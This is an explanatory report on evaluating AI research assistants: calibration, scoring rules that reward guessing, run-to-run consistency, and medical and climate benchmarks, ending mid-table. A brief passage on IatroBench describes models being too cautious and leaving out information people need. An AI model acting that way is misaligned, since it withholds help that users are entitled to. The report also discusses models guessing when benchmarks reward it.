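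One argument supported the false claim that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread abroad despite a ban in China. Its supporting points, that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, sounded sufficient, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Under a stricter passing mark, which Ought chose after seeing the results, only one of the 25 false claims passed, but 14 of the 24 true ones failed.

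### Cheaper checks

Traceable steps make errors easier to find, but they don't prove an answer is right. In the double-blind example, a reader who gets only "yes" has to read the paper to check it, while one who also gets the two quotes can see that they come from different experiments. Someone screening thousands of papers can sort the exclusions by reason and may discover that one badly worded criterion caused dozens of them. Links to source passages save the reader from searching for each passage, though they don't reveal what the tool overlooked.

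Faster checks also allow larger tests. Suppose a team has 25 hours to check extracted values, and links to the source passages cut the time per value from 25 minutes to ten. The team can then check 150 values instead of 60. If it finds no major errors in 150 values, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate of major errors is below 2%. With 60 values, it could only say that the rate is below about 5%.

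## Does the tool signal doubt, and does it answer the same way twice?

An adviser with one free afternoon can check only some of the claims in a 100-claim report, even when every claim links to its source passage. If the assistant accurately marks doubtful claims, the adviser can check those first. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

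In this fictional example, tool A states its confidence in each of 100 answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| All answers | 100 | 80 | 80% |

Tool A is perfectly calibrated, because at every confidence level its stated confidence equals the share of answers that are correct. Tool B gets 88 answers right but states 99% confidence in all 100. Suppose the adviser has time to check 40 answers and spots every error among them. With tool A, the adviser checks the 40 least confident answers and finds 17 errors, which leaves three. With tool B, every answer has the same stated confidence, so the adviser checks 40 at random and finds about five of the 12 errors, which leaves about seven. Tool B would need to be 95% accurate to leave as few errors as tool A.

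The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers correct at each confidence level, weighted by the number of answers at that level. The error is zero for tool A and 11 points for tool B. But a tool that stated 80% confidence in every answer in the table would also have an error of zero, and the adviser couldn't tell from its confidence which answers to check.

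*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) therefore prefers AUROC for judging whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.79 for tool A and 0.5, no better than chance, for the tool that always states 80% confidence.

### What declining costs

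If tool A declines the 40 questions it is least sure about, it gets 57 of the remaining 60 right, or 95%. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, falls from 100% to 60%. The user avoids 17 wrong answers but loses 23 right ones. If declining a question does no harm in itself, declining these 40 is worthwhile whenever a wrong answer does more than 1.35 times (23/17) as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong drug dose easily meets that condition, but a weak suggestion for background reading may not.

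The loss of coverage matters more when the questions the tool declines have something in common. If most of the 40 were about test scores, the adviser would get a reliable report on enrolment and almost nothing on learning. If the tool skipped the trials with the most complicated tables, and those trials had found smaller effects, its estimate of the average effect would be too high.

When a screening tool is uncertain about a paper, it should keep the paper for a person to read. In Lau and Golder's case studies, Elicit often failed to do this.

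### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep guessing because most tests reward it. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that is only 20% sure gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits what it doesn't know. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". Searching the web doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better than admitting doubt whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

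Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its average score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is one point at a threshold of 50%, three points at 75% (the paper prints two, but its formula gives three) and nine points at 90%. A tester can raise the threshold to see whether the model declines more often and makes fewer errors.

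The review of benchmarks shows that the incentive exists but doesn't measure how much guessing it causes. Developers could also penalise wrong answers in training, whatever the public leaderboards reward. That includes OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked.

### A test that penalises wrong answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, describe such a test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The original version has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, which models must answer from memory. The instructions say it is better to admit not knowing than to be wrong. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1, and a declined or partly correct answer 0. The final score is the average multiplied by 100.

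In the first results, from November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, at 4.8.

Scores have since risen a lot, even though the new version dropped questions that had become too easy. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, answering 68% of questions correctly, but its score implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Excluding declined and partly correct answers, Gemini was right about 93% of the time and Fable about 76%. Gemini was therefore safer for a user who can look elsewhere when it declines,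 despite its lower accuracy.

With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, a model still gains on average by answering when it is 60% sure, which is too lenient for a drug dose. A nine-point penalty raises that threshold to 90%. The same answers would then score about 18 for Gemini and about −130 for Fable, though both models would probably decline more often if told the penalty.

The best model also depends on the field. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. These models are now outdated. For v1.1, Artificial Analysis presents the domain scores as a colour chart with a separate scale for each domain, so readers can see which model leads in health but not whether models are more reliable in health than in law. The six domains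 do not include economics or climate science.

### Confidence after a search

Searching for sources can make a research assistant more accurate, but also more confident in the answers it still gets wrong. For *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small Qwen model without search, with search, and after training it to search. On one set of factual questions, its accuracy rose from 15.5% to 34.3% and then 43.1%. On the questions it got wrong in all three set-ups, its average confidence also rose, from 88% to 90% and then 95%.

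Running code had the opposite effect on maths problems. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a program gives clear feedback, while search results are noisy.

They then rewarded small models for good calibration as well as right answers. Expected calibration error fell by up to 68%, with little loss of accuracy, which supports the idea that what developers reward affects how models express doubt. *DualStake* (2026) also found that deep research agents are usually overconfident without such training. Confidence in the evidence an agent had gathered was better calibrated than confidence in its final answer, so it might be better for developers to show users the confidence in the evidence.

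These results come mainly from short questions with known answers. A long cited report has dozens of claims and no answer key, so *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) considers ordinary calibration methods largely unworkable for such reports and proposes an agent that estimates its confidence as it writes. *Think Through Uncertainty* tested confidence claim by claim on four sets of long answers, including biographies, but general factual writing is a different task from combining 35 trials. Venkit and colleagues measured how often deep research answers were both one-sided and very confident, but this doesn't show whether the confident statements were right more often than the less confident ones.

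Good calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026), the small model Llama 3.1 8B had an expected calibration error of 4.6 points on TriviaQA and 38.6 points on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The paper lists calibration for specific high-stakes fields as future work.

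In a direct test, an assistant would attach a confidence level to every claim in its cited reports, and experts would check a sample at each level. Checking 100 claims at each of four levels would take about 167 hours, at the 25 minutes per claim needed in the DeepFact study.

### The same question twice

Elicit tells users on its help page that they "can't count on" getting the same answer twice. Answers may differ because a user changed a setting, such as a filter, or because the company updated the tool. They may also differ at random, partly because the underlying language models' output varies and partly because Elicit sometimes adds randomness to get a wider range of answers.

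Chance alone can change an agent's conclusion. In *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) ran an agent ten times on each of 20 questions, using a search service designed to give consistent results. Two runs on the same question gave different final answers 62% of the time.

In a separate experiment, randomness was added at a single step. Two runs disagreed 51–55% of the time when that was the first step and 32–35% when it was the third. An early difference changes what the agent looks for next, so the runs have more time to diverge.

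Zhai and colleagues made the agent more consistent by giving its notes and reasoning a fixed format and, in the early steps, using only search queries that several independent attempts had proposed. Disagreement fell from 62% to 38%, and accuracy rose from 24% to 36%. With only 20 questions, the rise in accuracy is uncertain, but the changes don't seem to have reduced accuracy.

The sources can vary even more than the answers. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times on 27 April 2026. For each pair of reports, they divided the number of items that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. The median was 0.12 for named entities, such as organisations and products, and just over 0.01 for web addresses. A typical report cited 79 addresses, so two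 reports would have shared about two.

This result comes from one system and one prompt. Different pages can also support the same point, so the conclusions may have varied less than the links. The search engine may have caused some of the variation. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports that the same query, sent twice in quick succession, returned noticeably different results, and that the difference was larger after a week.

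Literature search results also vary from run to run. In *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows* (March 2026), Leon and Kudelka tested four tools over sixteen runs, collecting up to 20 papers per run and comparing them with a librarian's list. When they asked in ordinary language, the tools often returned too few papers, many records failed checks, and few papers matched the librarian's list.

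Leon and Kudelka also had the tools write Boolean queries, which join search terms with words such as AND and OR, and ran these in the Scopus database. More of the records were then traceable, but the set of papers still changed between runs, even when the individual records were correct. A database normally returns the same papers for the same query on the same day, so the changes probably came from the tools writing different queries. A reviewer can avoid this by saving one query and reusing it.

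Drift can be useful to someone who pools the results of several runs. If each run had an independent 70% chance of finding any given trial, three runs would together find about 97% of the trials. But more runs won't find the Zambian trial if every query leaves out the word "bursary".

### When every run agrees

If two runs give different values for the same fact, at least one is wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong, so it was guessing.

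Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence. After Zhai and colleagues' fixes, two runs matched 62% of the time, but only 36% of the answers were right. Both runs can therefore have been right in at most 36% of pairs, so at least 26% of pairs matched without being right.

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 claims. 800 are right and stay the same on every run, 100 are wrong in the same way every time, and 100 are wrong in a different way each time. Running the tool a second time and discarding the claims that change raises accuracy from 80% to 89%. More runs would not raise it further, because the remaining errors are the same every time.

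In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as self-consistent if a model repeated it in all 15 extra attempts. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent ones. The models tested date from 2024, but if the pattern still holds, repeating a question will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

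The same can happen with data analysis. *When Stability Fails* (2026) found that three models gave almost identical results each time they analysed the same gene data, yet some of those results had no genes in common with the statistical reference.

Asking a different model helps more than asking the same one again. Only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors from one Qwen model were also self-consistent errors for a larger Llama model. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, especially when both are accurate.

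In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimate that ten AI judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, because their errors have an average correlation of 0.21. The standard formula for *n* equally correlated judges, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1) × 0.21), gives the same result. By this formula, any number of such judges would provide less information than five independent ones.

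Models can also agree on an answer for different reasons. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a test of clinical decisions, two models gave the same answer 94% of the time but shared only 9.3% of the medical concepts they cited.

Several models may also make the same mistake because they were given the same material. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examines models that search US companies' annual reports for debt covenants, the conditions lenders set for borrowers. The models are given the same selected passages and the same rules, so a bad choice of either can change the result without reducing agreement. Likewise, three models given only the abstract of the grandmothers' pension trial will all reject it.

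## What has been measured in medicine?

Suppose a doctor asks an assistant how to treat a urinary infection in a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The assistant recommends co-trimoxazole, a common antibiotic, and cites a trial in which the drug cured most patients. The trial exists and supports the claim. But co-trimoxazole strengthens the effect of warfarin, so taking both can cause serious bleeding.

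A test of an AI research assistant in medicine has to check each answer against both its source and the patient's circumstances. It also needs current guidelines, since doctors stop recommending an antibiotic once local bacteria resist it. An answer should lose points for treating a few case reports like a large trial, or for omissions, such as not mentioning that fever and back pain can mean a kidney infection. Missing a bleeding risk should lower the score more than recommending an unnecessary urine test.

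The main citation studies in medicine test only whether sources exist and support the claims. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that a cited source should also be adequate for the user's situation and what they intend to do.

### Medical citations

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced SourceCheckup, which uses AI agents to check medical answers against the sources they cite. They tested seven models on 800 questions of the kind people commonly ask. SourceCheckup split the answers into statements and judged whether the cited sources supported them, covering about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Doctors' independent assessments of the citations confirmed the results.

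Depending on the model, 50–90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources, and the sources sometimes contradicted the answers. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half the answers contained at least one unsupported part. These models are now outdated.

The two figures for GPT-4o also show that unsupported statements were concentrated in some of the answers, unless most answers contained only one or two statements. Slightly more than half of all answers were fully supported. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported.

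Newer models rarely invent medical references, but they still get many wrong. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a study by Shin, Lee and colleagues in which three models wrote 270 review articles on cardiology with web search on. The researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, a database of medical papers, and found problems with 11.5% of those from GPT-5.5, 29.2% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of the errors were outright fabrications, or about 11 references if each model supplied a third of the total.

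In 77% of the errors, the reference had a valid PubMed identifier that belonged to a different article. This does not show that real papers were cited for claims they don't contain, as Yesil Science reports. If the title is right and only the identifier is wrong, a reader can still find the paper easily, and it may support the claim. The error rates are therefore not comparable with SourceCheckup's 30%. The difference in error rates between popular and obscure topics narrowly missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance (P = 0.052), so it is poor evidence for the news report's conclusion that both are equally error-prone.

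Shin and colleagues also tested a way to catch these errors called chain-of-verification, in which a language model generally writes questions about a draft, answers them separately and uses the answers to find mistakes. Experts had judged 270 references and found 62 with problems. The method flagged 60 of the 62, including every fabrication and every misattribution, and wrongly flagged about three of the other 208. Because there were so few bad references, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is wide, from about 89% to 99%.

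At these rates, someone with 1,000 references from GPT-5.5 could check about 124 flagged ones by hand instead of the full list, and would miss only four bad ones. But the method checks only references, so it would not flag the co-trimoxazole trial.

Fabrication also seems to be rare in OpenEvidence, a tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave it 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 citations, an average of 33 per answer. They found no confirmed fabricated references and three abstracts with attribution errors. They did not test whether the references supported the claims, and a doctor between appointments is unlikely to have time to check that many.

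### Criteria written by doctors

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores an answer by what doctors think it should contain. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 realistic health conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that they wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion adds or subtracts points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). GPT-4.1 decided which criteria an answer met and agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another.

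*ClinConsensus*, which presents a test based on Chinese clinical practice, calls this scoring compensatory, because points gained on one criterion make up for points lost on another. Suppose someone describes sudden chest pain, and the criteria give seven points for telling them to call an ambulance and 13 for explaining the possible causes clearly. An answer that explains the causes clearly but doesn't mention the ambulance scores 65%. The ClinConsensus test instead requires an answer to cover enough of the criteria to reach a threshold. HealthBench partly addresses the problem with a separate measure of a model's worst responses.

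Another criticism, from *GAPS* (2025), is that HealthBench does not formally link its criteria to the quality of the evidence behind them. A habit that many doctors share could earn as many points as a treatment backed by large trials. GAPS generates its criteria from clinical guidelines, which fixes this problem where guidelines exist and are up to date.

HealthBench no longer separates current models well. In November 2026, the InclusionMed Collaboration ran it on eight models, from GPT-6 Astra to the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B (*InclusionMed*, 2026). Their scores had a standard deviation of at most four points out of 100, so the collaboration left HealthBench out of its index of medical tests.

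HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, tests models on 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with consultations, documentation or research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of them came from doctors trying to make models fail, and that OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. A score of 60 therefore doesn't mean that a model fails 40% of ordinary requests.

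At launch, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical staff. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0. Doctors who wrote answers with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, and doctors don't train to write chat replies.

Before the launch, doctors also tried ChatGPT for Clinicians in 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. The product's score of 59.0 measures how much of an ideal answer to a difficult question it included, while the 99.6% requires only that the doctor found nothing unsafe or inaccurate. If each conversation had one response, about 28 responses were not rated safe and accurate. The percentage would also count a fatal dose the same as a minor slip.

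*InclusionMed* reports independent results for newer models, which answered each case eight times. The table shows six of these models' scores on HealthBench Professional, grouped by the main skill a case requires.

| Model | Patient communication | Clinical decisions | Safety and ethics | Medical calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 | 56.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78.5 | 62.9 | 59.9 | 51.8 |
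| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 48.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.4 | 57.5 | 48.4 | 51.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.4 | 51.2 | 21.0 | 42.6 |

The ten highest-ranked models in the index, which combines five tests, were all better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions. This is a concern because a well-phrased answer is easier to trust. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked sixth overall, but its safety and ethics score was about a third of GPT-6 Astra's.

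Some of these scores rest on few cases, since all five tests together contain only 32 about patient communication and 34 about calculation. The judge was GPT-5.4, which may have raised the scores of the two OpenAI models at the top by favoring its own family.

Across the ten models, the median pass rate was lowest (66.1%) on criteria for gathering and clarifying information. In the urinary infection example, this is when an assistant would ask what other medicines the patient takes.

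OpenAI also monitors live conversations about health. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of responses with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months, but it doesn't give the starting rate. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%, and a doctor might accept a tool with a rate of 0.29% but not one with a rate of 2.9%.

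### Weighing errors by the harm they could do

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested models on 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, the researchers used language models to suggest good and bad actions, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug, and had doctors review the list, which gave 4,249 actions in total. Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 means leaving the action out could cause severe harm, a 1 means taking it could, and ratings from 4 to 6 mean the balance is uncertain. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it so.

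In the first version, from December 2025, the researchers tested 31 models, most of which are now outdated. The worst model gave advice that could cause severe harm in 22.2% of cases, and the best did so in about 9%. Omissions made up half of all harmful errors but 76.6% of the severe ones.

Whether the worst models were more dangerous than no advice depends on whether one counts severe errors or the cases they affected. A control that offered only reassurance made 29 severe errors, while the two worst models, o4-mini and GPT-4o mini, made about 40 each. But the control's errors affected about 29 of the 100 cases, and no model's errors affected more than about 22, because a bad answer often contained several severe errors.

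Ranking models by safety gave a different order from ranking them by accuracy. Safety scores correlated at 0.61 with scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, so one explains only about 37% of the variation in the other. Safety scores did not correlate significantly with scores on MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice exam lists the right answer among the options, so it can't test whether a model would produce that answer without seeing it.

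The omission figures may be too high. The automated judge often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might well add without being told. Still, when the NOHARM team checked the revised version in 2026, the judge's ratings matched doctors' ratings about as closely as doctors' ratings matched one another.

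Harm from omissions also varies by topic. *IatroBench* (2026) rates this harm on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2, now outdated, averaged 0.7 on ten "golden hour" scenarios (emergencies in which delay is dangerous) and 1.8 on nine scenarios about harm reduction, which means making risky behaviour such as drug use less dangerous. A model that is too cautious about a subject can do harm by leaving out information the person needs.

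The 2026 version of NOHARM tests each case with ten variations and gives mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24. Weighted recall is the total weight of the appropriate actions an answer includes, divided by the total weight of all appropriate actions. Suppose omitting either of two actions would cause severe harm and omitting any of three others would cause mild harm, for a total weight of 51. An answer with only the first two actions scores 48/51, or 94%. An answer with just one of those two and all three others scores 27/51, or 53%, even though it includes twice as many actions. Weighted precision works similarly for the actions an answer recommends, and the main score is the harmonic mean of the two measures.

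Under the same weights, tools with equal accuracy can differ in expected harm. In this fictional example, each tool makes 1,000 recommendations. A mild error could be an unneeded blood test, a moderate error could be an antibiotic that leaves the patient ill for another week, and a severe error could be the overlooked warfarin.

| Tool | Correct | Mild errors | Moderate errors | Severe errors | Weighted harm |
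|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90 | 8 | 2 | 202 |
| B | 900 | 60 | 25 | 15 | 620 |
| C | 950 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 500 |

A and B are both 90% accurate, but B's expected harm is about three times A's (60 × 1 + 25 × 8 + 15 × 24 = 620). C makes half as many errors as A, but its expected harm is more than twice A's.

The weights are open to dispute. NOHARM uses 1, 8 and 24 because they gave a stable ranking of models, not because of evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. But people who disagree about the weights may still choose the same tool. If a moderate error is a third as bad as a severe one, tool A does less harm than tool C whenever a severe error is more than about 4.6 times as bad as a mild one, and few doctors would put the figure lower than that.

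Expected harm also depends on how often doctors catch each kind of error. If a doctor notices 80% of dangerous recommendations but only 20% of dangerous omissions, ten omissions would do as much damage as 40 recommendations, because eight of each would get past the doctor. A developer could include this in the weights, but would first have to measure how often doctors notice each kind.

Rating thousands of actions for harm takes doctors many hours. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes using a panel of language models instead. This would save doctors time, but the models may all fail to flag the same danger.

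### Clinical search tools against general models

Three comparisons from 2026 disagree about whether doctors get better answers from specialised tools, such as OpenEvidence, or from general models.

| | Oermann and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | NOHARM, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 500 benchmark questions and 100 real queries from doctors | 620 real queries from doctors | 100 specialist consultations, with variations |
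| Judges | Three AI models for the benchmarks, 12 doctors for the real queries | Doctors | AI judge applying doctors' ratings |
| Better result | General models | OpenEvidence | Clinical tools |
| Funding or ties | OpenEvidence alleges an undisclosed conflict of interest | OpenEvidence helped collect the data and paid the doctors | Mostly public and charitable grants; some authors consult for Google |

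Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published the first comparison in *Nature Medicine* in June. They compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. On licensing-exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On HealthBench questions, GPT scored 88.0% and the two clinical tools scored just over 60%.

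Peer reviewers pointed out that general models may have seen the benchmark questions in training. Spichak (2026) explains in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the researchers therefore added 100 questions based on doctors' real queries. Three doctors from a group of 12 judged each response for correctness, clarity, completeness and avoidance of harm, without knowing which tool had written it. The general models again did better. This is the strongest part of the study, though clear writing may have raised the general models' ratings, and the researchers published only a sample of the questions.

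OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It claimed the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann stands by the results and says the team disclosed its interests as the journal required.

A second study soon gave the opposite result. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used 620 queries that doctors in 30 specialties had submitted to OpenEvidence. Spichak reports that OpenEvidence did better than the general models in what appears to be this study. None of the researchers worked for OpenEvidence, but the company helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the doctors who judged the answers.

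Blind judging limits the funding's influence on individual ratings, but it can't correct for the choice of questions. Doctors send OpenEvidence the questions they expect it to answer well. Adam Rodman, one of NOHARM's senior authors, told Spichak that he uses it for simple look-ups such as drug doses and takes tricky cases to a general model. If other doctors do the same, a sample of OpenEvidence queries contains too few tricky cases. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early evaluations, found that the tool did best on structured questions covered by guidelines and was less consistent on complex cases.

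The NOHARM result is harder to explain that way, because its cases were difficult enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, and four clinical tools still did better than four leading general models. Some of the difference between studies comes from how the tools were prompted. General models did best with a prompt asking for a complete plan, while clinical tools often did better without one. A comparison may therefore favour the clinical tools if every tool gets only the question, and the general models if every tool gets the detailed prompt.

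Companies turn such results into simpler claims. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) announces that its clinical tool, LiSA, ranked first on NOHARM, ahead of OpenEvidence, Doximity and Glass Health. Ranking first on 100 cases may mean little. In the 2025 version, LiSA was one of the five top models, whose rates of severe harm were statistically indistinguishable.

All three comparisons judged written answers, not what happened to patients. A severe error in NOHARM would harm a patient only if a doctor followed the advice and added nothing to it. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who prefers OpenEvidence to general models, told Spichak it would be "crazy" to follow all its recommendations for every patient. Most of the cases were also puzzling but not urgent, so the results may not apply to a hospital ward.

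There is even less evidence about patients who ask for themselves. None of the five tests in *InclusionMed* is designed mainly for patients, and 318 of its 338 tasks with an identifiable country were set in the United States. A woman who takes warfarin and asks about her own urinary infection may not know that the drug matters. NOHARM can't show whether a tool would ask her about it, because the test supplies the relevant details at the start.

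## What has been measured in climate science and economics?

Researchers have tested AI answers far less in climate science and economics than in medicine, and a good answer has to contain different things in each field.

In a fictional example, a scientific assessment projects that heavy rainfall in a coastal region will likely increase by 2081–2100 under a high-emissions scenario (medium confidence). An assistant cites the right page but writes that "climate change is making heavy rainfall worse in the region". This presents a projection as an observation and omits the period, the scenario, and the qualifiers "likely" and "medium confidence". A city engineer sizing drains for the next 20 years could be badly misled.

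A good climate answer specifies the region, the period and the scenario (the assumptions about future emissions). It separates what instruments have recorded from what models project, and includes how sure the scientists are.

### Confidence and likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has two scales for uncertainty. One of them, confidence, has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level based on the amount and quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. Statements with very low confidence hardly ever reach the final reports.

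Likelihood describes the outcome, and each term stands for a range of probabilities.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The same statement can rate differently on the confidence and likelihood scales. For example, anyone can have very high confidence that a fair coin is about as likely as not to land heads. Small changes of wording also matter more than in ordinary prose. If an assistant rewrites "unlikely" as "not expected", a reader may think the chance is close to zero, when it could be one in three.

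### Recovering the experts' confidence

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *ClimateX*, tested whether language models can identify how confident the IPCC is in its statements. They collected 8,094 sentences that end with a confidence label from the three main volumes of the IPCC's latest assessment, hid the labels on 300 of them and asked models to supply the missing labels. There were four possible labels, so random guessing would get 25% right. GPT-4 got 44.3%, or 47.0% after seeing four examples, and three people without climate expertise got about 36%. The models tended to overstate confidence in statements that the IPCC had rated low or medium.

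The OpenAI and Cohere models in that test are long outdated, but one finding matters for any test of this kind. The models were much better at telling the levels apart in the volume published before GPT-3.5's training data ended than in the two published afterwards. They may have been reproducing labels from their training data instead of judging evidence, though the volumes also cover different subjects, which could explain some of the gap.

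The same researchers repeated the test with newer models in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025). Without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48.7% right, which is too close to GPT-4's 47.0% to count as progress on a test of only 300 sentences. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash more time to reason made it more overconfident. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on the other 7,794 sentences got 53.7% right, more than any of the large models without search, so the topic and wording of a sentence must give some clue to its label.

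With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score jumped to 89.3%. The IPCC reports are online, and each sentence ends with its label in brackets, so a model that finds the sentence can copy the answer. That skill is useful in a research assistant, but it doesn't show that the assistant could judge the strength of evidence the IPCC hasn't rated, such as a paper from last month. It also doesn't show that the assistant would keep the label without being asked, as the engineer would need.

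### Open-ended climate questions

In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) evaluated whole answers from seven models, all now outdated, to 300 questions. The questions came from popular web searches, a website that rebuts climate myths, and Wikipedia articles. Three people with relevant education rated each answer on four aspects of presentation and four of content. The content aspects included whether the answer addressed the right place and time and whether it conveyed uncertainty.

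Presentation scored consistently higher than content. In a follow-up with GPT-4, clarity averaged 4.34 out of 5, while completeness averaged 2.72 and uncertainty 2.73. Describing the criteria in the prompt raised completeness to 2.97 and uncertainty to 2.92, while clarity fell to 4.24. The answers were only three or four sentences long, which left little room for caveats, but the researchers thought the models also used that room badly. The ratings were mostly unrelated to whether a source supported the answer, so a citation check would have been a poor substitute for them.

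The most thorough recent test is *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025). It uses questions that people had typed into a climate chatbot, roughly 30 on each of six topics, and about 29% of them are still open scientific questions. A language model drafted the marking criteria for each question. Six senior academics, five of them climate scientists with leading roles in IPCC or US assessments, then finalised the criteria and had to add details the model had missed, such as scenarios in which warming passes a target and later falls back below it.

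The researchers compared models' answers with "hybrid" answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the hybrid answers, and people, mostly PhD students and postdocs in the field, edited them. The table gives Elo ratings. A larger gap between two ratings means that the higher-rated answer wins more of the paired comparisons.

| Source of answer | Automated judge | Experts | Senior scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
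| GPT-5 | 1150 | 906 | 1040 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1135 | 1115 | 1149 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1018 | 950 | 959 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 969 | 1015 | 943 |
| Hybrid | 945 | 1015 | 910 |

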